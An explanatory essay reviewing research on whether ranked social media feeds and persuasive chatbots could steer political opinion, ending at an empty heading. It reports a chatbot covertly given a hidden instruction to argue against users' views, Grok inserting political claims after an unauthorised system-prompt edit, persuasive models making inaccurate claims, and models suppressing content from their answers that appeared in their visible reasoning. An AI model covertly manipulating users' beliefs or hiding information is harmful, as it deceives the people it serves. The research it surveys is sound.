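A ruler could try to change people's opinions instead of looking for disloyal people. Social media companies already choose which posts billions of people see and in what order. Unlike using lie detectors, changing a ranked feed costs a company very little and can affect every user at once. It is less clear how much these changes affect people's opinions.

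### How ranking works

A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a person follows, newest first. A ranked feed sorts posts by a score, and often adds posts from accounts the person does not follow. Twitter, now called X, published its scoring formula in 2023. It was the first major platform to do so, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*. For each post, software predicts how likely the user is to take various actions, such as liking it or replying to it. It multiplies each probability $p_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the results:

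$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i \, p_i$$

The feed puts the highest-scoring posts at the top. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, by CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, gives some of the scoring weights relative to that of a retweet (a repost to one's own followers). The table applies these weights to two posts, using invented probabilities.

| Action | Weight | Sober news report | Provocative claim |
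|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 4% |
| Retweet | 1 | 2% | 1% |
| Reply | 27 | 0.2% | 2% |
| Reply that the author answers | 75 | 0% | 0.5% |
| **Score** | | **0.124** | **0.945** |

The provocative claim scores more than seven times as high, although this user is less than half as likely to like it. Giving replies a large weight is enough to cause this, even if nobody at the company favours provocation.

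X released newer code on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. The feed still ranks posts by a weighted combination of predicted user actions, but a model based on the chatbot Grok now makes the predictions, according to *X algorithm* by Grok's developer, xAI. The company says it has removed every hand-designed feature and most rules of thumb. This makes a political slant harder to find by reading the code, because it could lie in what the model has learned from users' behaviour.

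Ranking a feed by a person's clicks could gradually narrow what they see. Suppose a feed starts with equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing posts, and a user clicks on 12% of the left-wing ones and 8% of the right-wing ones. If the software fills the next feed in proportion to those clicks, 60% of it will be left-wing. After five rounds the figure is 88%, although the user's tastes have not changed. Real ranking systems are more complicated and may deliberately add variety, so the example shows only how a mild preference could lead to a lopsided feed.

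### Choosing, sorting and steering

The American activist Eli Pariser popularised the term "filter bubble" in 2011. *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023) cites his warning that ranking by predicted engagement can surround people with like-minded sources, which may then polarise them.

People use "filter bubble" for three different things. The first is people choosing friends and newspapers that share their views, which they did long before ranking software existed. The second is software sorting posts by taste, so that left-wing users see more left-wing posts and right-wing users more right-wing ones. Pariser's warning is about this second kind. The third is a platform's owner steering everybody in the same direction, for example by promoting one party's posts to its supporters and opponents alike. A ruler who wanted to control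 minds would need steering, since sorting strengthens whatever opinions people already have, including hostility to the ruler.

One-sided feeds are common, but extremely one-sided feeds are not. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) examined what all active adult American Facebook users saw in the summer of 2020. The median user got 50.4% of posts from friends, pages and groups with the same political leaning, and 14.7% from the opposite side. Only 20.6% of users got more than three-quarters of their posts from like-minded sources, though that is still about 48 million of Facebook's 231 million American users. Political posts made up only about 7% of what the median user saw.

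Most of this one-sidedness probably comes from people's own choices. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the earlier paper, cites evidence that Facebook's ranking contributes to the one-sidedness but is not the main cause.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

During the 2020 American presidential election, academics worked with researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, on several large experiments on how feeds affect political attitudes. Meta had agreed that it could not block publication.

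In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the ranked feed to a chronological one for three months. They spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and more untrustworthy content on both, and on Facebook they also saw less uncivil language and more posts from moderate friends. The switch did not significantly change their political knowledge, their opinions on issues or their affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than the other.

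Nyhan and colleagues tested the filter bubble more directly in an experiment with 23,377 Facebook users. For three months, they kept the ranked feed for a random half of the users but ranked all posts from like-minded sources lower. Those sources then supplied 36.2% of the posts these users saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group. Posts from the opposite side made up less than half of the replacements, and the rest came from politically mixed sources. The users with altered feeds also became more likely to click on or react to the like-minded posts they still saw.

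None of the eight main political attitudes changed measurably. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations (SD) of zero, and Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more on all eight. A shift of 0.12 SD would move someone from the 50th percentile of the population to about the 55th.

These experiments are strong evidence that a few months outside the bubble do not make people less partisan, but weaker evidence that the bubble never influenced anyone, because most participants had presumably used ranked feeds for years before the experiments. Nyhan and colleagues warned that adding like-minded content might polarise people more than removing it depolarises them, but chose not to test this for ethical reasons.

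### An imitation of YouTube

Liu and colleagues tested more one-sided feeds. They built a website that looked like YouTube, filled it with real YouTube videos and recruited 8,883 people for four experiments. Three of these imitated a filter bubble. Each participant saw a first video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose the next from four recommendations, and so on for up to five videos. Two of the four recommendations agreed with the video just watched in the balanced version, and three did in the slanted version; the rest disagreed.

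The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Liberals chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often than they did with balanced recommendations, and conservatives chose them 12 points less often. Their opinions hardly changed. The clearest exceptions came from one of the minimum wage experiments, where slanted recommendations made conservatives more conservative by 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Moderates who had started with a conservative video moved by 0.05.

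The fourth experiment imitated a "rabbit hole", in which each video is more extreme than the last, but this didn't substantially change opinions either. Liu and colleagues also found that YouTube's actual recommendations did not become more extreme, and that extreme videos tended to lead to slightly more moderate ones.

Moderates who started with a liberal video ended up with different opinions from those who started with a conservative one. The gap was two or three times the smallest effect of ranking that the experiments could reliably detect. So the videos could persuade people, but replacing one recommendation in four was too small a change to matter much. A platform owner who chose the same first video for everybody might have more influence than software that ranks videos by each viewer's taste.

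Sessions averaged 23 minutes, which is long for a persuasion experiment but short compared with years of watching YouTube. Liu and colleagues do not rule out slower effects or effects on a small, vulnerable group.

### Seven weeks on X

The best evidence that a ranked feed can change opinions comes from *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026). In the summer of 2023, when the experiment ran, X let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one, so the researchers could work without the company's help. They could also find people who were not using the ranked feed and switch it on for them, which the Meta experiments had not done.

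They recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov. About 76% were already on the ranked feed, which was the default, and 24% had chosen the chronological one. The researchers paid everyone to use a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, so some people switched feeds and others kept the one they had. In total, 4,965 people completed the final survey, and about 85% of them said they had mostly or always used the assigned feed.

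The table compares people who switched feeds against those who started on the same feed and stayed. Effects are in standard deviations, and for opinions, positive numbers mean a more conservative or pro-Kremlin position.

| Outcome | Switching ranking on | Switching ranking off |
|---|---|---|
| Use of X | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | 0.08 | 0.00 |
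| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| All policy and news opinions combined | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Party loyalty and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

All the effects of switching ranking on are statistically significant except the last, while none of the effects of switching it off are. About 25% of those who switched to the ranked feed thought the criminal investigations into Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Negative views of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, were also more common, at 41% compared with 33%.

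These shifts are small, and Gauthier and colleagues could not measure them very precisely because only about 1,200 participants had started on the chronological feed. The 95% confidence interval for the combined index runs from 0.04 to 0.21 SD. The shifts seem to have come almost entirely from Republicans and independents. Democrats' opinions barely changed, although the sample was too small to establish that difference firmly.

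### Why switching it off changed nothing

Gauthier and colleagues asked participants to install a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in both their ranked and chronological feeds. Posts in the ranked feed had nearly five times as many likes on average. News organisations supplied 11% of posts in the ranked feed, compared with 27% in the chronological feed, while political activists supplied 27%, compared with 22%. Conservative posts were 2.9 percentage points more common in the ranked feed, and liberal posts were 1.0 point more common.

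People who switched to the ranked feed began to follow some of the accounts it showed them. By the end, 11.7% of those who switched followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The increase was concentrated in the accounts of conservative political activists, and there was no similar increase for liberal accounts.

This would explain why switching the ranking off had no effect. Suppose a user follows an activist after seeing one of the activist's posts in the ranked feed. If the user later returns to the chronological feed, the activist's posts will still appear, because that feed shows everyone the user follows. Gauthier and colleagues checked what the participants' chronological feeds would contain after the experiment. The feeds of people who had switched to the ranked version contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts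 than the feeds of people who had not. People who switched the ranking off kept following the same kinds of accounts as before.

It also changes how to read the Meta results. Guess and colleagues removed the ranking but left every friendship, page and group in place, including any that people had first come across through the ranking. They found no change after three months, which shows that chronological feeds are a poor remedy, at least over that period. But the ranking could already have had a large influence, a small one or none.

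Separate evidence supports the idea that following an account can change opinions. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) describes a field experiment during the 2024 American election campaign that gave young adults quiz rewards for following progressive-minded video creators. Their policy views moved to the left. The rewards, not a ranking algorithm, led them to follow these creators, so the influence does not depend on the algorithm or on one party's message.

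However, the asymmetry on X may partly reflect differences between the people who had chosen each feed. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were older, better educated and more interested in news. Reweighting the two groups to look alike did not remove the asymmetry, but an unmeasured trait, such as a stronger wish for control, could still contribute to it. Facebook and X also differ in what people post, so the X result does not prove that Facebook's ranking once changed opinions in the same way.

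The experiment also doesn't show that anybody at X intended the shift. It took place after Elon Musk bought the company but about a year before he publicly endorsed Trump, and Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study that found the platform's ranking already favoured right-wing content in 2016. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), thinks the shift may be a by-product of ranking for attention at a time when the most engaging political posts were conservative. If he is right, the same software could push people leftwards in a country or decade where the most engaging posts were left-wing.

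### Feeds that researchers designed to change attitudes

If ranking can move attitudes by accident, it might move them more when someone designs it to. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested this with a benign aim, reducing hostility between Democrats and Republicans. They held a competition for new ranking methods and tested three of the entries alongside two methods of their own. A browser extension altered volunteers' Facebook, Reddit and X feeds for up to six months around the 2024 presidential election. The 9,386 participants included a control group whose feeds were not altered.

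Two of the methods ranked posts higher if they showed qualities such as curiosity or compassion, and one of those two methods also ranked insults and moral outrage lower. A third replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. A fourth recommended posts that contradicted stereotypes of the two parties, and the fifth added news from 95 credible sources across the political spectrum.

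Taken together, the five methods reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 SD. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other one shrank by about 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. That would undo roughly two and a half years of the average rise in American polarisation. The two most effective methods were adding news, and demoting outrage while promoting constructive posts. Each reduced polarisation by about 0.04 SD. The methods had no detectable effect on news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for political violence.

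With the new feeds, people spent 0.37 minutes a day less on Facebook and 0.2 less on Reddit, but 0.32 minutes more on X, changes too small to ruin the platforms' business. People also reported slightly worse experiences, mostly because of the added news and the posts that challenged stereotypes.

The effect might be larger if a platform adopted such a ranking itself. Stray and colleagues could not change feeds on phones, where most people use social media. Politicians and influencers also had no reason to write differently for a few thousand volunteers, but they would adapt if every user had the new ranking. A platform owner with less benign aims would have the same advantages. Five methods designed by specialists had a much smaller effect over several months than X's ordinary ranking had in seven weeks, but the two experiments measured different attitudes, and feelings about the other party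 seem harder to shift than opinions about the news.

### Whether this is an early form of mind control

The comparison with mind control is partly fair. One company decides how to rank posts for everyone on its platform, and on X a single person owns the company. About 21% of American adults use X, according to a 2025 Pew Research Center survey cited by Science Media Centre Spain. A teacher or a party newspaper has to argue in the open, but a user can't see the posts that the software has moved out of sight. Gauthier and colleagues note that a platform can change its algorithm at any time without researchers finding out.

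The influence may also outlast the feed that caused it, because people keep following the accounts they followed while using it. If so, a ruler could steer a feed for a few months, make it neutral before outside inspectors examined it, and still keep the influence. But the evidence for this is indirect, because nobody surveyed the participants again months after the X experiment. Their opinions may have faded even where they still followed the accounts.

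Small shifts can add up over a population. If all American users of X reacted like those who switched to the ranked feed, their views on the Trump investigations would shift by 5.5 percentage points, or about 1.2 points across all American adults, which might matter in a close election. This estimate is probably too high, since the participants were active users and most people on X already had the ranked feed. Party loyalty did not change. The University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026), a summary from the university where Hodler works, suggests that loyalties may need much longer than a few weeks to shift. A ruler who needs soldiers to obey and citizens to stay at home depends more on deep loyalties than on opinions about current events.

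Companies tune today's feeds for commercial rather than political goals. The Knight First Amendment Institute describes them using measures such as the length of a visit, because they can sell users' attention to advertisers. The resulting feeds do not even match what users say they want. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* found that people did not prefer the political posts that Twitter's ranking selected for them. The absence of a political goal depends on the current owners, since an owner who had one could alter the ranking weights.

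The more basic objection is that bubbles divide people. Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, simulated Italian Twitter between 2018 and 2022 to measure how much politicians and news outlets shared audiences. Giving every simulated user a chronological feed made the audiences less separate in every month studied. Experiments on individuals cannot detect such a change, because it is in the pattern of connections between people rather than in their opinions. However, the simulation assumes that the ranking shows people what similar users have shared, which makes the result less surprising. It also reproduced the real changes in separation only moderately well.

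Separate audiences make it harder for advanced societies to come to hold the same basic values, which is one of the routes to a singleton that Bostrom describes. They also make it harder for a government to win everybody over with one message. Yet division might help a ruler who already has power, because opponents who read different news and distrust one another will struggle to organise a common protest, much as they did in districts full of Stasi informers. None of the feed experiments measured whether people became less able to organise.

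Sorting and steering can also happen together. X's ranking raised the conservative share of political posts from 5.4% to 9.3% among Democrats and from 52.4% to 54.2% among Republicans and independents. Democrats therefore saw more from the other side than in a chronological feed, which is the opposite of what Pariser's theory predicts. But most of the people whose views shifted were already open to the message. On this evidence, pushing everyone in one direction strengthens the views of an owner's supporters without converting opponents, and may leave the two camps further apart.

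Filter bubbles in Pariser's sense are therefore a poor example of mind control. An owner who steers a feed is a better example, but still a weak one, given the small effects in these experiments. All the experiments took place in the United States or used American volunteers, who can turn to another platform, a newspaper or a friend with different views. The same ranking might have a much larger effect under a regime that ran every platform and closed every newspaper, because it would have less competition for people's attention. The regime would still be choosing among posts that other people had written, whereas a chatbot can write a new argument for each reader.

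## Persuasion by chatbots: how strong it is and how well it can be delivered

Unlike a post in a feed, a chatbot can respond to a reader's objections. It can also hold millions of conversations at once. Experiments since 2025 have found that chatbots persuade people strongly once a political conversation begins, but getting people into one is much harder.

### How to measure a change of mind

Most of these experiments ask people how far they agree with a political statement, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each person then talks with a chatbot that has instructions to argue for the statement, and rates it again. A control group has no such conversation, or talks with a chatbot about something harmless. In simplified form, the effect is

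$$\text{effect} = (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{persuasive chat}} - (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{control}}$$

If average agreement rises from 40 to 54 in the first group and from 40 to 41 in the control group, the effect is 13 percentage points (pp). Subtracting the control group's change removes any change caused by answering the same question twice. The average does not show whether, for example, everyone moved 13 points or a quarter of them moved 52 points and the rest did not move.

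People might also report a new opinion just to please the researchers. Surveying them again months later is a partial check, because an answer given only to please them is unlikely to last that long.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Some participants instead read a 200-word persuasive message that a model had written. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message with GPT-4o, and 52% more persuasive with GPT-4.5. A month after people talked with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained.

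The experiments also compared ways of making a chatbot more persuasive.

| Change | Average gain (pp) |
|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one of about the same size | 3.5 |
| Software that picks the most persuasive of several replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
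| Arguments tailored to the individual | 0.4 |

The researchers trained software on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would shift the listener. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to shift the listener most. This raised the effect of a small free model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 to 9 percentage points, which made it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Governments and their opponents would therefore not need a leading AI company to build a persuasive chatbot.

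To train a chatbot to persuade, a state would need records of which conversations changed people's minds. A national chatbot would supply plenty of conversations, but where people hide their opinions, software trained on those records would learn only which replies made people pretend to agree.

The small gain from tailoring is surprising, given how much governments and companies spend on personal data. The result suggests that a surveillance file would add little to a chatbot's persuasiveness. However, the researchers gave the models only a person's existing opinion, the reasons for it and nine facts such as age and political party, and a police state could supply far more.

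The number of factual claims mattered most. Each extra claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 percentage points more persuasion, and instructions to supply information persuaded people more than instructions to tell stories or appeal to moral values. But the claims became less accurate as their number rose. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

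The errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to invent facts, it made more false claims but did not persuade more people. A dishonest ruler would therefore gain little from the lies themselves, but could ignore inaccuracies that might embarrass a company.

### Against debaters and canvassers

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared chatbots with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The people they talked to did not know whether they were talking to a human or a chatbot.

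| Human persuaders | Effect (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last lead comes from a separate comparison, in which the AI did slightly better. During coaching, the debaters could practise against the AI, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. They made more factual claims afterwards, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

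When the researchers limited the AI to the coached debaters' message length and speed, it lost its lead and was exactly as persuasive as they were. It normally wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Under the limits, the number of claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

So the AI's advantage came from how much it could say. This result is a poor guide to spoken conversation, where nobody can take in 300 words at a glance. Saying so much may also become a weakness if people learn to distrust large numbers of claims, but the participants showed little sign of that. How strongly they felt that a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the persuader's claims were false.

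In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of the participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp, which is indistinguishable from zero.

The persuasive effect probably fades fastest at the start. In the 2025 experiments, about two-fifths of it remained after one month. If it kept fading at that rate, only about 1% would remain after five months, but in the later study about 15% remained after five to ten months. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and issues.

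### From opinions to actions

A ruler needs people to obey, inform or turn out for a rally, and their ratings of a policy are weak evidence of whether they will. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as electoral reform, nuclear weapons and opposition to face recognition. Signing meant giving a name and email address to the campaign's website. In the first of two experiments, a conversation with a chatbot raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points. In the second, which used newer models and other strategies, the share rose by 19.7 points.

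The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most were not the ones that won the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and instructions, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Fifteen cases are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but the second experiment found a similar mismatch. Facts about the issue were among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to get signatures. The best of the eight at getting signatures was a combination of the other seven.

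A likely reason is that the two effects occur in different people. Opinions moved mostly among those who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who did. A ruler with many lukewarm supporters might therefore be able to use chatbots to get them to act, but this is less useful for winning over a hostile officer. An opposition movement could mobilise its sympathisers in the same way if it had access to a chatbot that would help.

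Signing a petition also takes very little effort. In a separate task, participants could raise money for the campaign by clicking a button up to 100 times, and the conversation added only 2.3 clicks. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that their AI raised average donations from a £1 bonus by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers, but neither had a detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later.

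### Eight weeks of stealth persuasion

All of those participants had agreed to a conversation meant to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion during ordinary chatbot use. They built a service resembling ChatGPT and recruited American voters to use it however they liked, such as for planning trips or checking facts. After four weeks they randomly divided 3,160 users into three groups.

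In the stealth persuasion group, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. It was told to do this in a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, and only when the subject came up naturally. The other groups used an unaltered chatbot for eight weeks. At the end, one of these groups had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against the user's view.

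| | Eight weeks of stealth | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitudes (SD) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a scale from 1 to 5 | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month (pp) | 1 | 21 |
| Typical length of the argument (words) | 54 | 212 |

The overt result agrees well with the British experiments. Its shift of 0.49 on a scale from 1 to 5 is 12% of the scale's length, close to the 12.9 percentage points that Hackenburg and colleagues measured. The stealth effect only just differs from zero, and seven weekly surveys during the experiment did not detect it.

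Stealth persuasion failed partly because basic income rarely came up in conversation. Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone to encounter the subject. After five weeks only a third of the treated group had, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page. Even then, the chatbot never mentioned basic income to 40% of the treated group, although the researchers were paying them to hold ten conversations a week.

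Rarity explains only part of the small effect. Among users who did encounter the argument, the estimated effect was still only 0.068 SD, and users whose habits gave the chatbot more openings were no more persuaded than the rest. A passing remark is probably much less persuasive than a sustained argument. The effect may also fade over time. Velez and colleagues estimated a larger effect, 0.14 SD, for people who gave the chatbot an opening to raise the subject in the last day before the final survey, but this analysis was unplanned and the researchers had not chosen the group at random.

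Users whose chatbot had the hidden instruction were slightly more likely to find the service biased, and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They did not use the service less during the experiment, but they would have lost money by stopping.

A determined company could push harder than this, because Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions, kept them restrained and did not train a model to persuade. But they chose an issue on which few Americans have firm views and which comes up far more easily than most. Economic problems featured in 1.8% of conversations on their service, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion.

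### Strength and reach

These results fit together once strength is separated from reach. Let $q$ be the share of a population that has a persuasive conversation, $e$ its immediate effect and $k$ the share of the effect that remains later. The average shift across the population is

$$\Delta = q \, e \, k$$

Suppose 5% of people willingly have one long political conversation with a chatbot that is trying to persuade them. If the effect is 12.9 percentage points, the average across the population shifts by 0.6 points at first, and about 0.1 points of that remains after most of a year. With the right timing, this could change the result of an election decided by a few thousand votes, but it would do little to keep a regime in power.

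Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. But advertisements reach people who never asked for them, while chatbots usually reply only to people who ask them something. In one week of September 2026, about 0.5% of American conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, were about elections or voting, and under 6% were about politics or social issues of any kind, according to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues.

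The strongest public models are now newer than any in these experiments. The models that competed with human persuaders included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and users in the stealth experiment mostly talked with DeepSeek V3.2. Newer models may well persuade better, but they have less room to do so by writing more. In a typical conversation with an AI competing against a debater, reading its six messages of 294 words each would take about seven minutes, half the length of the conversation. A better model would have to make each claim more persuasive. It also wouldn't make people talk about politics more often.

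### Automated influence campaigns

A campaign can make up for a shortage of willing listeners by contacting people first. Older language models could already write the material. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* tested models including Llama 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, and only three of them refused a significant number of requests. Those three refused far more often when asked to write as a right-wing character than as a left-wing one.

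Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations have begun using AI to exchange text messages with voters. AI does the work of paid staff, so the need for staff no longer limits these operations. Platforms still try to block false accounts, and recipients can ignore a stranger's message. People in the experiments stayed in the conversation for a median of 14 minutes because they had signed up for a paid survey.

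A ruler can reach people more easily than a foreign operation can, because the ruler can order platforms to deliver the messages. But a citizen who knows the state is behind a message may discount it. Velez and colleagues cite evidence that a chatbot persuades less when people think it is biased.

### The Grok episode

In May 2025 somebody changed the politics of Grok, a widely used chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, without telling its users. Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated replies. According to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), this went on for a few hours, and one user who received such a reply had asked about a baseball player's statistics.

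The cause was an edit to the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before it sees a user's message. xAI said the edit was unauthorised and directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported that the company admitted somebody had bypassed its review of such changes. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts and have staff monitor the chatbot around the clock, according to an AFP report carried by SpaceDaily.

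Despite the safeguards, Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler" in July, after a further change of instructions. In NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), the machine-learning specialist Patrick Hall said that language models do not precisely understand their system prompts, so an edit can have results its writer did not foresee.

The May episode is good evidence that one edit can change what a chatbot tells its users overnight, but it doesn't show that the replies persuaded anyone. Users noticed at once because the claims were so out of place. When Velez and colleagues made the same kind of change discreetly, users barely noticed it, but their views changed very little. A company that wants a large effect has to make its chatbot raise politics more often or argue harder, and either makes discovery more likely.

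Discovery matters only if people can act on it. Users of Grok could complain on X, read about the edit in the press and switch to another chatbot. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) found wide differences between six developers' systems. OpenAI's tended to accommodate whatever politics the user expressed, one of Google's almost always declined to take a position, and Grok accommodated conservatives but gave liberals centrist answers. This variety lets users compare systems, but a ruler who controlled every developer could remove it.

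### What states do to chatbot answers

China's government already controls much of what Chinese companies' chatbots say. Rules from 2023 require them to uphold "core socialist values", and any service offered to the public that could influence opinion or mobilise people has to pass a security assessment before release. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models. When the questions were in Chinese, four Chinese models refused to answer between 10% and 60% of them, while no foreign model refused more than 2.8%. Some answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

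The gap was much smaller on less sensitive topics, which suggests that the censorship rules cause much of it, though Pan and Xu do not claim to have proved this. ChatGLM, the model that refused least, was released before the rules took effect, but its university background might also explain why it refused less.

Omissions are harder to spot than refusals. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found that DeepSeek rarely refused outright. Its final answers often left out material that appeared in its visible reasoning, especially material about civic rights and public mobilisation, and sometimes used the phrases of official propaganda.

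The pattern of refusals shows what the censors, or the companies trying to satisfy them, fear. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the same political requests and changed only the country. Chinese models refused more often when the request concerned China. They also refused requests to help organise people more often than requests to help criticise the government, even when the plan was a peaceful gathering in support of the government. So far this looks more like an attempt to stop chatbots from helping crowds form than an attempt to persuade anyone.

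States influence foreign chatbots too, through the text that companies use to train them. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines a large public collection of Chinese web pages of the kind developers use. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, closely matched articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected, 41 times the number of pages from Chinese Wikipedia. Among pages that mentioned certain political leaders and institutions, the share reached 24%.

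Waight and colleagues tested whether such text affects a model's answers by giving a small open model extra training on scripted news. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Commercial models show a similar pattern. Human judges compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions about China in different languages, and found the answer to the Chinese version more favourable to the government 75% of the time.

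The effect extends beyond China. In 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders, models gave more favourable answers about the government in the local language where the press was less free. This finding is a correlation, but it held when Solomon Messing, one of the researchers, reran the audits on current models for the website solomonmg. He found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers.

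Small languages are especially exposed to official text because they have less independent text to dilute it. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media supplied up to 17.8% of the Uyghur web data.

Developers can filter state propaganda out of the text they use to train a model. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes doing this with Russian text for a model for European languages, and cites a network of more than 190 websites that French officials exposed in 2024 for spreading pro-Russian material across Europe. But not every company resists state influence, and some chatbots' deference to governments may be accidental. AP's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports a study by Meta's Oversight Board, which found that Claude would write a pamphlet criticising Donald Trump or King Charles but not one criticising the leaders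 of China, Saudi Arabia or Thailand.

Other governments are following China's example. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could use alignment research, cites reports that Vietnam, Thailand, Russia, Belarus and Iran have intervened in chatbots or planned state-approved ones. All this evidence concerns what chatbots write, not what their users came to believe.

### Compulsory conversations

A ruler could solve the problem of reach by making conversations compulsory at school, at work or as a condition of receiving a pension. If the model's output is priced at $10 per million tokens, six messages of 294 words, or about 2,350 tokens, would cost 2.4 cents. One conversation with everybody in a country of 16 million would cost about $380,000, plus the charge for processing people's replies, and would take 3.7 million hours of people's time.

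Fading would require the ruler to repeat the treatment. Suppose each monthly conversation adds $e$ points and a share $k$ of the total shift survives until the next one. The shift just after a conversation then settles at

$$S = \frac{e}{1-k}$$

With $e$ at 12.9 and $k$ at 0.4, the effect would settle at about 21.5 points just after each conversation and fall to 8.6 before the next. This assumes that the conversations add up in full and that people do not tire of them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues leave the effect of repeated conversations to future research.

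No experiment has forced people to talk to a chatbot. The closest have paid them to, but paid volunteers can leave and have nothing to fear from disagreeing. People forced to take part might resent the chatbot, skim its messages and type whatever ends the session soonest, and the state would then wrongly record that they had been persuaded. The policies in these experiments also mattered less to people than a brother's imprisonment would. No one knows whether a chatbot could talk someone out of that kind of grievance, or talk a general out of a coup.

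### Censorship of rivals

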